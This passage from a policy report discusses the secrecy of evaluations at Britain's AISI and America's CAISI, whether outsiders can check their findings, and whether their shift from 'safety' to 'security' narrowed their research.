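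Outsiders can run AISI's software but usually not its private tasks, and in biology they can check even less. CAISI has done many evaluations under agreements with American developers, but its detailed public assessments are mostly of Chinese models. Outsiders cannot tell how many serious problems CAISI found in the evaluations under those agreements. Readers of the public reports could easily conclude that Chinese models have more faults simply because CAISI publishes more about them.

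Some of this secrecy is justified. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, and a detailed report on weapons could help someone build one. Developers may also be less willing to share an unreleased model if its commercial secrets could appear in a government report.

These reasons justify more secrecy in some cases than in others. Once every leading model passes a hacking task, for example, an institute loses little by publishing it, and outsiders can then check whether the scoring was fair. Where publication would be dangerous, a second evaluator could examine the records in confidence, as AISI arranged for METR to do after the July incident. The Commons committee lists the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims among its ten gaps. It would be reasonable to verify the institutes' own claims independently too.

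### From "safety" to "security"

Finally, critics of the new names worry that institutes focused on "security" will study attacks and weapons but leave out harms such as unfair treatment by a biased system. Adam Beaumont, then AISI's director, defended the British name change in December 2025, writing that it reflected "a clearer, more focused remit" (AISI). An institute with about a hundred technical staff can't study everything, and other public bodies already deal with discrimination and data protection.

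The renaming of Britain's AISI seems to have narrowed its work less than critics feared. Since then, it has published on flattery by chatbots, election information, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and productivity at work, none of which is security in the ordinary sense. Its alignment research has also grown. But the original plan to test for bias and discrimination, the example critics care about most, has no clear successor, so they are right on that point.

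The American case is stronger. CAISI's focus on "demonstrable risks", in NIST's phrase, could discourage research on dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, including most of those that alignment researchers study. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, lists examples of the institute's projects, and the only one on bias concerns "foreign political bias". The list includes nothing on whether American models treat job applicants fairly.

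The choice of models can narrow the research as much as the choice of risks. In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or exceed the best general abilities of the time. This focus makes sense for spotting new dangers early, but it would leave out a cheap, older model that millions of people use.
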